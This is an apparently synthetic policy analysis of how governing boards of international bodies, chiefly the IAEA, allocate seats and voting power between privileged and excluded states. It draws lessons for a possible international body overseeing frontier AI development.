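# Board seats for states excluded from a restricted technology: existing governing boards and a frontier AI oversight body

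## What a board seat gives a state that is kept out of a technology

In most international organisations, a governing board of states makes decisions on behalf of a much larger membership. Board membership matters most where the members are unequal by design. A *privileged state* is allowed to hold a technology that the rules restrict, or has special standing on the board because of its technology, its money or a permanent seat. An *excluded state* lacks the technology or must do without it, and the other states expect it to accept the arrangement. The international bodies for nuclear energy, deep-sea mining, environmental finance, AIDS, and peace and security are all unequal in this way, and less favoured states hold seats on the board of each.

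The question has now come up for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. If a treaty allowed only a few *frontier states* to keep developing such systems, through their companies or agencies, the other states would give up something of great economic and military value and trust the few to handle it safely. They might well ask, in return, for seats on whatever body oversees the frontier states. No such treaty exists, though people have sketched several. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" as a counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and binds its other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty whose Executive Council would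 begin with the United States and China.

Governments outside the frontier have started to call for international oversight of AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement with 22 signatories, urges UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. It does not specify who would govern that institution. The statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

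Part of the case for wider membership is fairness. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), 118 of the 193 UN member states have not taken part in any of the seven major AI governance initiatives of recent years, and developing countries often bear the costs of compliance with hardly any influence on the rules. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) quotes the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, who told the Security Council in September 2026 that such countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) puts more weight on effectiveness. It argues that bad actors can evade a regime that covers only some states by moving or hiding their location.

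*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes how states were already arguing over board seats during the 1956 negotiations over the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Burma feared that reserving seats for the main producers of nuclear material would give some countries a "monopoly". India's delegate warned that a board dominated by a few industrial powers would create "in the atomic age a colonial situation".

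### Board, assembly, secretariat

"Every nation needs a seat at the table," the UN Secretary-General said in Shanghai in July 2026, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The value of a seat depends a good deal on the kind of organ. Amerasinghe (2009), in *Non-Judicial organs of organizations*, separates plenary organs, where every member state has a place, from organs of limited membership and from administrative organs. An assembly is plenary, a governing board has limited membership, and a secretariat, the permanent staff that carries out decisions, is administrative. The names can mislead. The "Board of Governors" is the plenary organ at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, but at the IAEA it has limited membership.

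Small governing bodies exist largely because they can act between assemblies. *Structure of IOs* (Annoni 2018) describes the usual pattern as a plenary body that meets perhaps once a year and an executive body that decides at shorter notice. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, has longer gaps between assemblies. According to its *Organization*, the GEF's Assembly of 186 countries meets every three to four years, and its 32-member Council meets twice a year. A country represented only in the Assembly would therefore miss six to eight Council meetings between one Assembly and the next.

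Assemblies also tend to have little power over the board. Many states at the 1956 talks wanted the IAEA's General Conference, where all members sit, to rank above the Board. Under the current Statute, the Conference elects part of the Board, approves the budget or sends it back, and may discuss and make recommendations on anything within the Agency's scope. The Board carries out the Agency's functions and controls the Director General and staff. An excluded state with a seat only in the assembly can therefore mostly just discuss and recommend.

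### Ways to fill a seat

Boards fill their seats in several ways, and the method determines whom the holder has to please. The IAEA has *designated seats*, which the outgoing Board gives each year, without a general election, to the states most advanced in nuclear technology. That criterion is open to dispute. In 1956 Egypt said that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it, and Belgium, whose uranium came from its colony in the Congo, claimed representation for producers as a right. Some delegates already spoke of the designated seats as permanent, which is understandable because a state that leads in a technology one year will usually still lead the next. A true *permanent seat* needs no annual renewal because the treaty itself names the holder, as the UN Charter does for five members of the Security Council.

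Other states generally get seats by election or by sharing them. A *regional seat* belongs to a named area, and states from that area usually hold it in rotation, so each state spends many years off the board for every term on it. A *constituency* is a group of states or organisations that shares one seat and chooses who fills it. The GEF's 186 countries share 32 seats, an average of nearly six per seat, so a member of a constituency usually has a representative on the board but seldom fills the seat itself. Some boards instead reserve seats for groups of states with a common interest. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, has separate seats for big consumers of the metals found there and for exporters of those metals.

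### Veto, delay and comment

A state's powers on a board are a separate matter from how it got its seat. It may be able to block a decision, delay it, or only discuss it, and a phrase like "a greater say" could mean any of the three.

In voting theory, a voter has a *veto* if it belongs to every coalition that can win, so no decision can pass without it (*Characterization of threshold functions*, 2016). Each permanent member of the Security Council has a veto over substantive decisions. An excluded state almost never has one, but it may have a share in a collective veto, which works only when enough other members vote the same way.

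*Delay* postpones a decision without blocking it. A *call-in* rule lets a few members force a matter onto the agenda of a full meeting. Under a *no-objection procedure*, a proposal passes unless a set number of members object before a deadline. Depending on the rules, those objections either defeat the proposal or send it to a meeting. A member that misses the deadline has in effect consented. The IAEA's General Conference can delay the budget by returning the Board's draft with recommendations, but it cannot write its own.

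How much an excluded state gains by delaying a decision depends on how fast the frontier state is moving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On a board that met as often as the GEF Council, postponing an item to the next meeting would take about six months. That would be nearly as long as the American lead, but the delay would have little effect if the frontier state could carry on without waiting for the decision.

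*Comment* is the right to attend and speak, and a *comment-only seat* carries this right without a vote. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has 28 board seats, eight of them non-voting, according to its *Constituencies*. The non-voting seats go to the World Health Organization and the World Bank, among others, and one is for public donors that do not belong to a voting constituency. People in such seats hear the arguments and can try to change minds, which gives them some influence on a board that prefers to agree without a vote, but they cannot vote against a decision if persuasion fails.

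### Counting a blocking minority

Excluded states have a collective veto if together they hold at least a *blocking minority*, the smallest number of votes that stops a decision under a given rule. If a board has *n* votes and a proposal needs *q* of them, opponents can stop it with *n* − *q* + 1 votes, because fewer than *q* then remain. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) similarly defines a coalition as blocking when neither it nor everyone outside it has enough votes to win.

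In this example, a board has 12 seats with one vote each, six for privileged states and six for excluded ones, and every member attends and votes yes or no.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Blocking minority | Excluded states that a united privileged group must win over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 7 of 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Two-thirds | 8 of 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Two-thirds in each group | 4 of 6 in both groups | 3 in either group | 4 |

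The right-hand column would matter most to a diplomat. Under a simple majority, the six excluded states can block a proposal only if they all vote against it, and one offer of aid or one chip licence may be enough to change a vote. When each group votes separately, three of the six can defect and the other three can still block.

If the privileged states instead have four seats and the excluded states eight, the eight can pass anything by simple majority or by two-thirds (exactly eight of 12), and the four can block nothing. If each group must separately reach two-thirds, a proposal needs three of the four and six of the eight, so two privileged states or three excluded ones can block it. A privileged group that expects to be outnumbered therefore has good reason to want separate counts, even though they also protect the excluded states from being won over one at a time.

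Rules on abstention, quorum and consensus can change how many states it takes to block a decision. The IAEA's Statute counts majorities of members "present and voting", a phrase that normally leaves out abstainers. On the six-and-six board, if one excluded state abstains, only 11 votes count and the six privileged states can pass the proposal alone. The Statute also requires two-thirds of the Board for a quorum. On a 12-seat board that would be eight, so five states could prevent a decision by staying away, while voting it down would take six. The Council of the European Union has a rule that makes blocking harder. In the model in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023), the support of 24 of the 27 members is enough to pass a proposal, so at least four must oppose it to block it. The GEF Council decides by consensus, which seems to let a single member block a decision,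 but whether it does depends on what the rules provide when consensus fails.

The *default outcome* is what happens if the board makes no decision. For example, an activity may stay permitted or stay forbidden. A blocking minority can secure only this outcome.

### Four questions for any board

To judge what a seat is worth on a particular board, one has to find out four things:

1. Who sits on the board, and who put them there?
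2. What does the board have jurisdiction over?
3. How many votes block a decision?
4. What can the privileged states do outside the board?

States negotiating over board seats can easily overlook the board's jurisdiction. Excluded states could hold a majority on a board that has no authority over the conduct they worry about. The institution described in the Finnish president's statement would set standards, enable verification and convene states. These functions do not include the power to permit or refuse the training of a model, so excluded states could not stop a training run even with a majority of the votes.

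The United States and China, the two leading AI states, already deal with each other directly outside the board. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. The US Treasury Secretary later described an understanding between the two presidents that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding did not appear in any written statement. The article also quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Other states would have trouble holding the two governments to an understanding they have not seen in writing.

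Privileged states can also leave. Finke found that existing arms control and environmental treaties mostly regulate how a single state withdraws and set no criteria for ending the whole agreement. For a treaty limiting frontier AI, Finke recommends a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. With that notice period, a block would restrain a determined frontier state for four months. The paper deliberately assumes a bad case, in which great powers comply mainly because a violation would hurt their reputation. Some other proposals would give signatories keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and a state with such a key would have leverage with or without a board seat.

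### Where the comparisons are weak

Of the five existing boards that offer evidence on these questions, the GEF Council and the Global Fund Board match the AI case badly, because their privileged states are donors and their decisions are about how to spend money. A developing country on the Global Fund Board votes on grants that donors have chosen to finance, whereas an excluded state on an AI board would vote on what a frontier state may do in its own data centres, which is far more intrusive. A donor that loses a vote can give less next time, which means fewer programmes. If a frontier state loses a vote and carries on training models, the risk that the board was meant to control remains.

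Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sort the precedents similarly in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They compare a body that sets and monitors safety standards to the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which deals with money laundering. They use the Global Fund as a model for a separate body that would spread access to advanced AI. The two funds are therefore good evidence on how states might share the benefits of AI, but much weaker evidence on whether board seats could restrain a developer.

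The other three boards are closer comparisons, but they are also imperfect. The IAEA designates members for their nuclear technology in general, so a state barred from nuclear weapons, such as Japan, can still hold a designated seat on its Board. The Seabed Authority controls a part of the ocean floor that belongs to no state, whereas AI companies train their models on national territory. The Security Council's permanent members got their seats in the settlement of 1945 and do not have to pass a technology test. Private companies build most frontier AI, and none of the five boards was set up mainly to supervise such companies. An order from a board of states would take effect at OpenAI or DeepSeek only if the US or Chinese government chose to enforce it.

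## How the IAEA fills its board seats

The IAEA, the model for several AI proposals, has a 35-member Board of Governors. The outgoing Board designates 13 members each year. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, 11 each year. Article VI of the IAEA's Statute sets out who qualifies.

### Article VI today

At least sixty days before the Conference meets, the Board designates the ten states "most advanced" in nuclear technology, including the production of source materials (mainly uranium and thorium). The Statute also divides the world into eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If none of the ten comes from a given area, the Board adds the most advanced state there. It currently designates 13 states, so three areas must have no state in the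 top ten. The Board does not announce which areas these are (according to Mayhew, 1957 was the only year it listed the top ten separately from the added states), but they are probably Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific.

Twenty of the elected seats belong to particular areas. Latin America has five, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, and the Middle East and South Asia two. The Far East has one, as does South East Asia and the Pacific. North America has none, but the Board designates both Canada and the United States. Of the other two elected seats, one goes to a state from any of the three Asian and Pacific areas, and the other to a state from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific. In practice, the states of an area decide among themselves whose turn it is before the Conference votes. A state in one of the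 20 area seats may not stand again for the following term, whereas the Board can designate the same state every year.

Daily Trust's *West Africa* (2026) lists every member of the Board after the election of 17 September 2026. The 13 designated members are those left after removing the 11 states elected that day and the 11 that IAEA (2025) lists as elected a year earlier.

| Area | Designated, to 2027 | Elected, to 2027 | Elected, to 2028 |
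|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | none | none |
| Latin America | Argentina | Chile, Peru | Brazil, Honduras, Mexico |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Belgium, Portugal | Greece, Sweden |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Lithuania, Romania | Slovakia |
| Africa | South Africa | Niger, Togo | Angola, Nigeria |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | Jordan, Saudi Arabia | Kuwait |
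| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | none | Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines | none |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars seven of the board's designated members from having nuclear weapons: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Africa.

A few designated seats do change hands. Argentina and Italy now hold the places that Brazil and the Netherlands held a year earlier. Brazil stayed on the Board because the Conference elected it in September 2026, and Argentina and Italy had both been sitting in elected seats. The ban on re-election applies only to a second term in the same category, so a state with a fairly large nuclear industry can alternate between designation and election. Belgium has done the same. It was on the 2024–25 Board (IAEA, 2024) and won an election in 2025. Its earlier seat must have been a designated one,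 because it could not have been elected for two terms in a row.

The IAEA has 182 members, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). Of these, 13 are designated states, and 12 cannot stand for election because no area group has admitted them. The remaining 157 or so compete for 11 vacancies a year. If they took strict turns, each would get a two-year term about once every 14 years.

### From 23 seats to 35

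The United States wrote the first draft of the Statute, and 12 governments, including the Soviet Union, India and Brazil, revised it in Washington in 1956. The draft had 16 seats: five for the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five for other principal producers and contributors, and only six for election. Israel commented that no other major international organisation used "so tortuous a method". India, whose delegate warned of a "colonial situation", was also the first to propose eight areas, and the 12 governments adopted a similar list. India benefited from the result, joining the first Board as the most advanced state in South Asia, and it holds a designated seat today.

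The 12 negotiating states settled on 23 seats. Ten were designated for technological advancement, under a formula much like today's but with five states in the top group instead of ten. Three more were designated for producers of source materials and suppliers of technical assistance. The Conference would elect the last ten. When 86 states met that autumn to approve the text, they had little room to change it because the 12 had agreed to defend their compromise, as South Africa's delegation later recalled. The Philippines proposed making the producers' and suppliers' seats elected, but declined to force a vote.

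The more serious dispute was over Africa and the Middle East, which the draft treated as one area. Liberia wanted to split it into two areas, each with an elected seat. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria wanted to keep one area but guarantee it two elected seats, and Mexico said that Latin America would then ask for a matching guarantee. Both amendments failed. According to South Africa, the vote on the second was tied.

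Three of the ten elected seats were floating seats, which belonged to no area. Several governments believed they had an unwritten understanding that one of these would go to Africa and the Middle East and two to Latin America, but other governments denied agreeing to this. At the first election, in 1957, Egypt won the seat reserved for Africa and the Middle East. Morocco failed to win a floating seat, and all three went to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey. The only other member from Africa and the Middle East was South Africa, which the Preparatory Commission had designated as the area's most advanced state.

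In 1961 the Conference approved an amendment, proposed by Iraq and Mexico, that raised the elected seats from 10 to 12 and reserved three for Latin America and three for Africa and the Middle East. At the same session it again declined to elect an African candidate. India's governor called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly".

Britain then proposed that two African states take part in the Board's work with every right except a vote. Some governors objected to "second-class membership", but none voted against the idea. The Board invited Ghana and Tunisia in 1962, and they took their places after that year's Conference had again elected no African state. These were comment-only seats, in this report's terms, and nothing in Mayhew's account suggests that they changed a decision. They were a stopgap until February 1963, when the amendment took effect and enlarged the Board to 25 members.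 An informal understanding had failed for six years to secure the area a second seat, but that autumn, at the first election under the amended Statute, the Conference elected Congo, Iran and Morocco to the three seats now reserved for it.

The next enlargement followed the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and required non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. At a conference, these states, now facing much closer supervision by the Agency, asked for a Board with a broader range of developing countries. The review that followed produced eight competing proposals. Pakistan argued that if there were to be permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states should hold them. The United States observed that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". In 1970 the IAEA's General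 Conference approved a Western-backed text over a Soviet-bloc alternative, by 54 votes to nine with 13 abstentions.

An amendment to the IAEA Statute that took effect in June 1973 abolished the separate seats for producers and suppliers, made Africa an area of its own and gave the Board 34 members, 12 designated and 22 elected. Until then, designated members had outnumbered elected ones.

China's seat was much easier to arrange. When the People's Republic joined the Agency in 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend raising the top group from nine states to ten. The amendment entered into force only in 1990, but China has sat on the Board since 1984. By then, developing countries had been asking for more elected seats for seven years. Canada questioned whether it was proper to reopen that subject so soon after the Board had agreed to add a seat for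 China.

The table shows how the balance has changed. The membership figures up to 1973 come from Egypt, which gave them to the Board in 1983. The last row shows the Board under the 1999 amendment, which is not yet in force.

| | Designated | Elected | Total | Agency members | Share of members on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 60 | 38% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
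| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 | 33% |
| 2026 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 182 | 19% |
| 1999 amendment, with 2026 membership | 18 | 25 | 43 | 182 | 24% |

### Why the 1999 enlargement is not in force

The campaign for more elected seats began in 1977, when Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for three more for Africa and two more for the Middle East and South Asia. They argued mainly that Africa had 25 of the Agency's 109 members but only 15 per cent of the Board, and that states in these two areas waited over nine years on average between terms, against less than six elsewhere. The United States replied that technical advancement and financial support should count as well as geography. Bangladesh said the United States "had discovered a new definition of equitable geographical distribution". Niger thought it absurd that the areas with the main uranium producers should struggle to make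 themselves heard.

Some objections to a bigger Board were practical. In a paper for a working group in the mid-1980s, the United States warned that a 44-member Board would find it harder to reach consensus, put more strain on the chair, cost more to run and perhaps become a legislative body rather than an executive one. Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden answered that a larger Board would be more transparent and would include more medium-sized states without nuclear weapons. The American worry was reasonable, but the debate was also about votes. Belgium said in 1985 that no revision could succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third", meaning enough seats to stop a decision that needs a two-thirds majority.

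The Board and the Conference referred the question back and forth for 22 years. In 1988, a working group agreed to open the Board's committees on technical assistance and on the budget to states outside the Board, a modest change that did not require an amendment.

The text that the Conference finally adopted on 1 October 1999 was based on a Japanese proposal. It would add three elected seats to the Board and five designated seats, which states receive because of their technology. The campaign had begun as a demand for elected seats, but the change would reduce elected members from 63 to 58 per cent of the Board.

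Any amendment to the Statute needs the approval of two-thirds of those voting at the Conference, and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all member states. The number of acceptances required therefore rises as states join. It was 96 in 2007 and 120 in 2025, and with 182 members it is now 122. The amendment had 68 acceptances in 2025. It gained about one a year between 2017 and 2025, while the number required has risen by more than one a year since 2007. At those rates the amendment will never take effect.

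Because two-thirds of members must accept the enlargement, a government that does nothing helps keep the Board at 35, whether or not it objects. The 1961 amendment also needed acceptance by two-thirds of members and got it in about 16 months, when the Agency had fewer than half as many members as it has now.

The amendment also has a condition that no earlier amendment had. The Board must adopt a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas, and the Conference must confirm it, each by 90 per cent of those present and voting. If all 35 governors vote, 32 must agree, so four can block the list. If 182 states vote in the Conference, 19 could block it.

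The threshold is so high largely because of Israel. In 1998 Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab members that they could accept any solution that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. Slovenia's modification the next year raised the threshold for the list from two-thirds to 90 per cent and required consensus within any area affected by a later change to the list. This won over enough states to pass the amendment but made it very hard to bring into force. Nobody has put a list to a vote. Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft existed. Some told him that the mere existence of one would be politically untouchable, and others said there were several.

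### States without an area

Because the Conference fills elected seats by area, a state that belongs to no area group cannot stand for election. Diplomats in Vienna call such states "arealess". The Secretariat does not assign countries to areas, and groups do not have to admit new members. In August 2023 Kazakhstan counted 17 arealess states and said it had been trying to join a group for 30 years. The wording of Article VI would still allow the Board to designate an arealess state as one of the ten most advanced, but states such as Samoa and Laos would not qualify.

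In the 1950s African states wanted more seats for their area, whereas arealess states want permission to compete for existing seats. Arealess states rely on Article IV of the Statute, which bases the Agency on the "sovereign equality of all its members". Their legal argument is strong, but the Statute gives no one the power to overrule a group that keeps an applicant waiting. The Conference could only encourage the groups to be flexible, which it did in 2023 by 99 votes to two, with 16 abstentions.

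A "Group of Friends" of the arealess states has since tried to get around the area groups. In November 2024, under Argentina's chairmanship, it suggested that an area group that had left an application unanswered should give up one elected seat, once, to an arealess state. This would penalize the group for not answering without forcing it to admit the applicant. Another paper, under Slovenia's chairmanship, proposed an area for each arealess state, with Kazakhstan in Eastern Europe and Israel in Western Europe. Neither proposal made progress.

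Kazakhstan had more success by threatening a contested election. Just before the 2025 Conference, it announced that it would run for the Far East's elected seat, which was due to go to the Philippines under the group's rotation. Some delegations feared that the dispute would take over the meeting. After negotiating on the plenary floor, governments agreed that the Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected before the Board met in November, a no-objection procedure that in this case favoured the excluded states. Kazakhstan reportedly asked to be listed separately from Kyrgyzstan, perhaps so that any state wishing to keep it out would have to object to it specifically. The Philippines took the Board seat, and Kazakhstan joined the group.

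By March 2026 the number of arealess states had fallen to 12. Kazakhstan Today's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan's Efforts to Promote the Principle of Sovereign Equality* (2026), which relays the country's foreign ministry, credits the 2023 resolution and names the five states admitted to area groups since then: Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Nepal. Kyrgyzstan is not among them. The ministry has an interest in crediting its own resolution, and for Kazakhstan the threat to run against the Philippines looks at least as important. Kazakhstan gained only eligibility, and it now has to wait its turn in a group that has one guaranteed elected seat and can compete for one of the floating ones.

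Most of the remaining states without an area have not accepted the 1999 amendment, although it requires a list that would assign each of them to one. Even if all 12 accepted it, they would not make up the shortfall, because total acceptances would reach only about 80 on the 2025 count.

### "Quasi-permanent membership"

From 2015, Iran used a regular Conference item on the Agency's efficiency to attack the designated seats. It said the Board had a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of states with advanced nuclear technology, and complained that the more representative Conference was subordinate to the Board. Britain replied that no organ of the Agency ranked above the Board in making policy. The United States considered the 1999 resolution the proper way to change the Board.

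Iran has a good case on the facts. All ten states that the Board designated for their technology in 1963 hold designated seats in 2026, counting Russia in place of the Soviet Union. China, Germany and Italy hold the other three. The seats that have moved mostly went to a neighbour in the same area, as when Argentina and Brazil changed places. "Self-perpetuating" is also fair, because the 13 designated members sit on the outgoing Board that chooses the next 13. Without a majority, they could not re-designate themselves alone, but Mayhew records no case of the elected members trying to remove one of them.

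The elected members would also have trouble proving that a designated state no longer deserved its place, since the Agency has never agreed on how to measure "most advanced". In 1988 a working group examined six criteria for allocating seats, including nuclear power, research capability, production of source materials and financial contributions, and concluded that no single one was enough. In the 1990s a group of experts found fair support for a set of indicators but could not agree on how to weight them. The outgoing Board therefore has to use its own judgement, and the easiest choice is to re-designate last year's members.

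There is still a case for continuity. During the 1969 review, India endorsed the view that the Agency needed its most advanced members to take part "directly and continuously", and the states with the largest nuclear industries have most of the expertise and most of the facilities that need safeguards. Designation by area has also kept Indian, African and Latin American governments on a Board that a simple ranking by technology might have left mostly to the industrial North. These arguments support having designated seats, but they do not explain why the states that hold them should help choose the next holders.

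Britain and the United States did not address that point in their replies. Britain discussed the Board's rank relative to the Conference. The United States relied on an amendment that would leave designation with the outgoing Board and add five more designated seats.

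## What the IAEA board's majority can and cannot decide

The Board's 35 members for 2026–27 include the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty. The other 29 have promised not to have nuclear weapons. Each member has one vote, so if the 29 agreed, they could pass any resolution, set the budget and meet the quorum with all six armed states absent. But they have no control over any nuclear arsenal and very little over the armed states' civil plants. The Board can enforce only the obligations that a state has accepted, and the weapon states have accepted very few.

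### Who has to let inspectors in

Joining the IAEA does not open a state's nuclear plants to inspection. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Agency applies safeguards to projects and materials it provides, and otherwise only when the parties to an arrangement, or the state itself, ask for them.

The NPT obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, as The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) explains. Each signs a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including material in plants it built without foreign help. The state declares what it has, and inspectors check the declarations.

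The NPT does not require this of the five weapon states. Each has instead signed a *voluntary-offer agreement*, under which it lists civil facilities that the Agency may inspect, and the Agency chooses a few to visit. The state can take a facility off the list and keeps the right to use nuclear material for military purposes, so inspections of American or Chinese plants do not verify a commitment to forgo nuclear weapons.

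The non-weapon states won even this concession by bargaining before they joined the NPT. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets, while their American competitors escaped both. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil facilities to Agency inspection, and Britain made a similar offer. Washington made its offer because it wanted the industrial states to sign the treaty, and they could still refuse. Neither offer resulted from a vote of the Board.

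### Powers and voting rules

The Board approves assistance projects and judges whether states comply with their safeguards agreements. Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy the breach and must report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off Agency assistance and ask for materials back. It may also recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights. These penalties could hurt a developing country that relies on Agency projects, but losing the Agency's help would have little effect on the United States or China.

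Most decisions, including a finding of non-compliance, need a simple majority. If all 35 members vote yes or no, it takes 18 votes to pass or block a resolution. The budget needs a two-thirds majority. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* extend the two-thirds rule to the appointment of the Director General and to changes in the rules themselves. On these questions, if all 35 members vote yes or no, it takes 24 votes to pass a proposal and 12 to block it. Abstentions do not count, and a tied vote fails. The board can reconsider a failed proposal after four months, or sooner if two-thirds agree.

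A simple majority may also add to the kinds of decision that need a two-thirds vote. In principle, 18 members could therefore require two-thirds to find a state in non-compliance, though members who expect to win such votes have no reason to agree.

The 29 non-weapon states rarely vote as a group, because many of them are American allies. On the 2026–27 Board, NATO members hold 13 seats. Australia, Japan and the Philippines, which have defence treaties with the United States, hold three more. If these 16 vote together, they need two more votes to pass an ordinary resolution when every member votes, and none when four of the others abstain. They also have more than enough votes to block a budget. Russia and China would need ten partners to block a budget, and 16 to defeat an ordinary resolution if every member voted.

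The two-thirds rule gave developing states a rare chance to delay a decision in 2009, when the Board had to choose a new Director General. Western governments mostly supported Yukiya Amano of Japan, and many developing countries preferred Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. Neither won two-thirds of the vote in March. Amano won in July by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. If the abstaining member had voted against him, he would have needed 24 votes and fallen short. The minority delayed his appointment by about three months but did not prevent it.

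Twelve members could also hold up the budget, but this would be awkward for developing states because the budget pays for the staff who run the assistance programmes they value and for inspections of neighbours they may not trust.

### What consensus gives a minority

Governors usually try to avoid voting. By custom, the chair consults members until nobody objects to a text, and the Board then adopts it without a vote. Members complain when others ignore this custom. In September 2026, after losing a vote, Iran's mission protested that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually", according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

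The custom of adopting resolutions without a vote gives a minority time, and sometimes a change in the wording, as long as the sponsors value unanimity more than their own text. The minority has no veto, because the sponsors can call a vote whenever they have enough support to win it. From 2003 until August 2005 the Board adopted all its resolutions on Iran without a vote. They were fairly mild, partly because Russia, China and many developing states would not have accepted anything stronger. In September 2005 the Western sponsors chose a stronger text, even though it would split the Board.

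### Recorded votes

These are some of the most important divisions since then. The totals fall short of 35 where members were absent or could not vote.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finds Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| November 2009 | Approves a fuel reserve in Russia | 23 | 8 | 3 |
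| December 2010 | Approves an IAEA fuel bank | 28 | 0 | 6 |
| June 2025 | Finds Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Tells Iran to account for its uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Repeats the demand | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Each of these proposals won at least 18 votes, an absolute majority of the Board, so the abstainers could not have stopped any of them by voting no. If they had all voted no in June 2025, for example, the resolution would still have passed by 19 to 14. Abstaining did let a government avoid offending either Washington or Tehran.

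The board's 2005 resolution on Iran found that the country had breached its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear work, but put off reporting it to the Security Council. Developing countries split. India, Ghana, Peru, Ecuador and Singapore voted in favour, while Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria, Mexico and Pakistan abstained, as did Russia and China. Only Venezuela voted against.

By February 2006 the five permanent members of the Security Council had agreed that the Board should report Iran to the Council. Russia and China now voted yes, as did Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted no, and South Africa, Algeria, Indonesia, Libya and Belarus abstained. Egypt voted yes after the sponsors accepted a line, which the United States had resisted, connecting the issue with the goal of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The line referred to Israel's presumed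 arsenal but imposed no duty on Israel.

**The fuel votes.** The 2009 and 2010 votes were about a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel, a benefit that richer states were offering to others. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, but a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also make material for a bomb. Supporters hoped the guarantee would give states less reason to build their own enrichment plants. Many developing countries suspected that it would turn into pressure to give up enrichment altogether, and in June 2009 their objections kept the Board from moving ahead.

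The Board then approved a Russian plan for a reserve on Russian territory. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against it. A year later it approved a bank that the Agency would own, with money from the American investor Warren Buffett, the United States, the European Union and others. The text confirmed that states kept the right to develop their own fuel production. No state voted against the bank, and Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained this time.

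The objectors did better here than in most disputes on the Board. The Agency could not own a fuel bank without the Board's approval, so inaction favored the objectors, and donors who wanted developing countries to use the bank had good reason to make it acceptable to them. The objectors delayed the bank by about 18 months and got a written assurance, but they did not stop it, and Kazakhstan now hosts it.

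In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, according to kumasi.city's *IAEA Board Condemns Iran For Nuclear Non-Compliance*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined soon afterwards.

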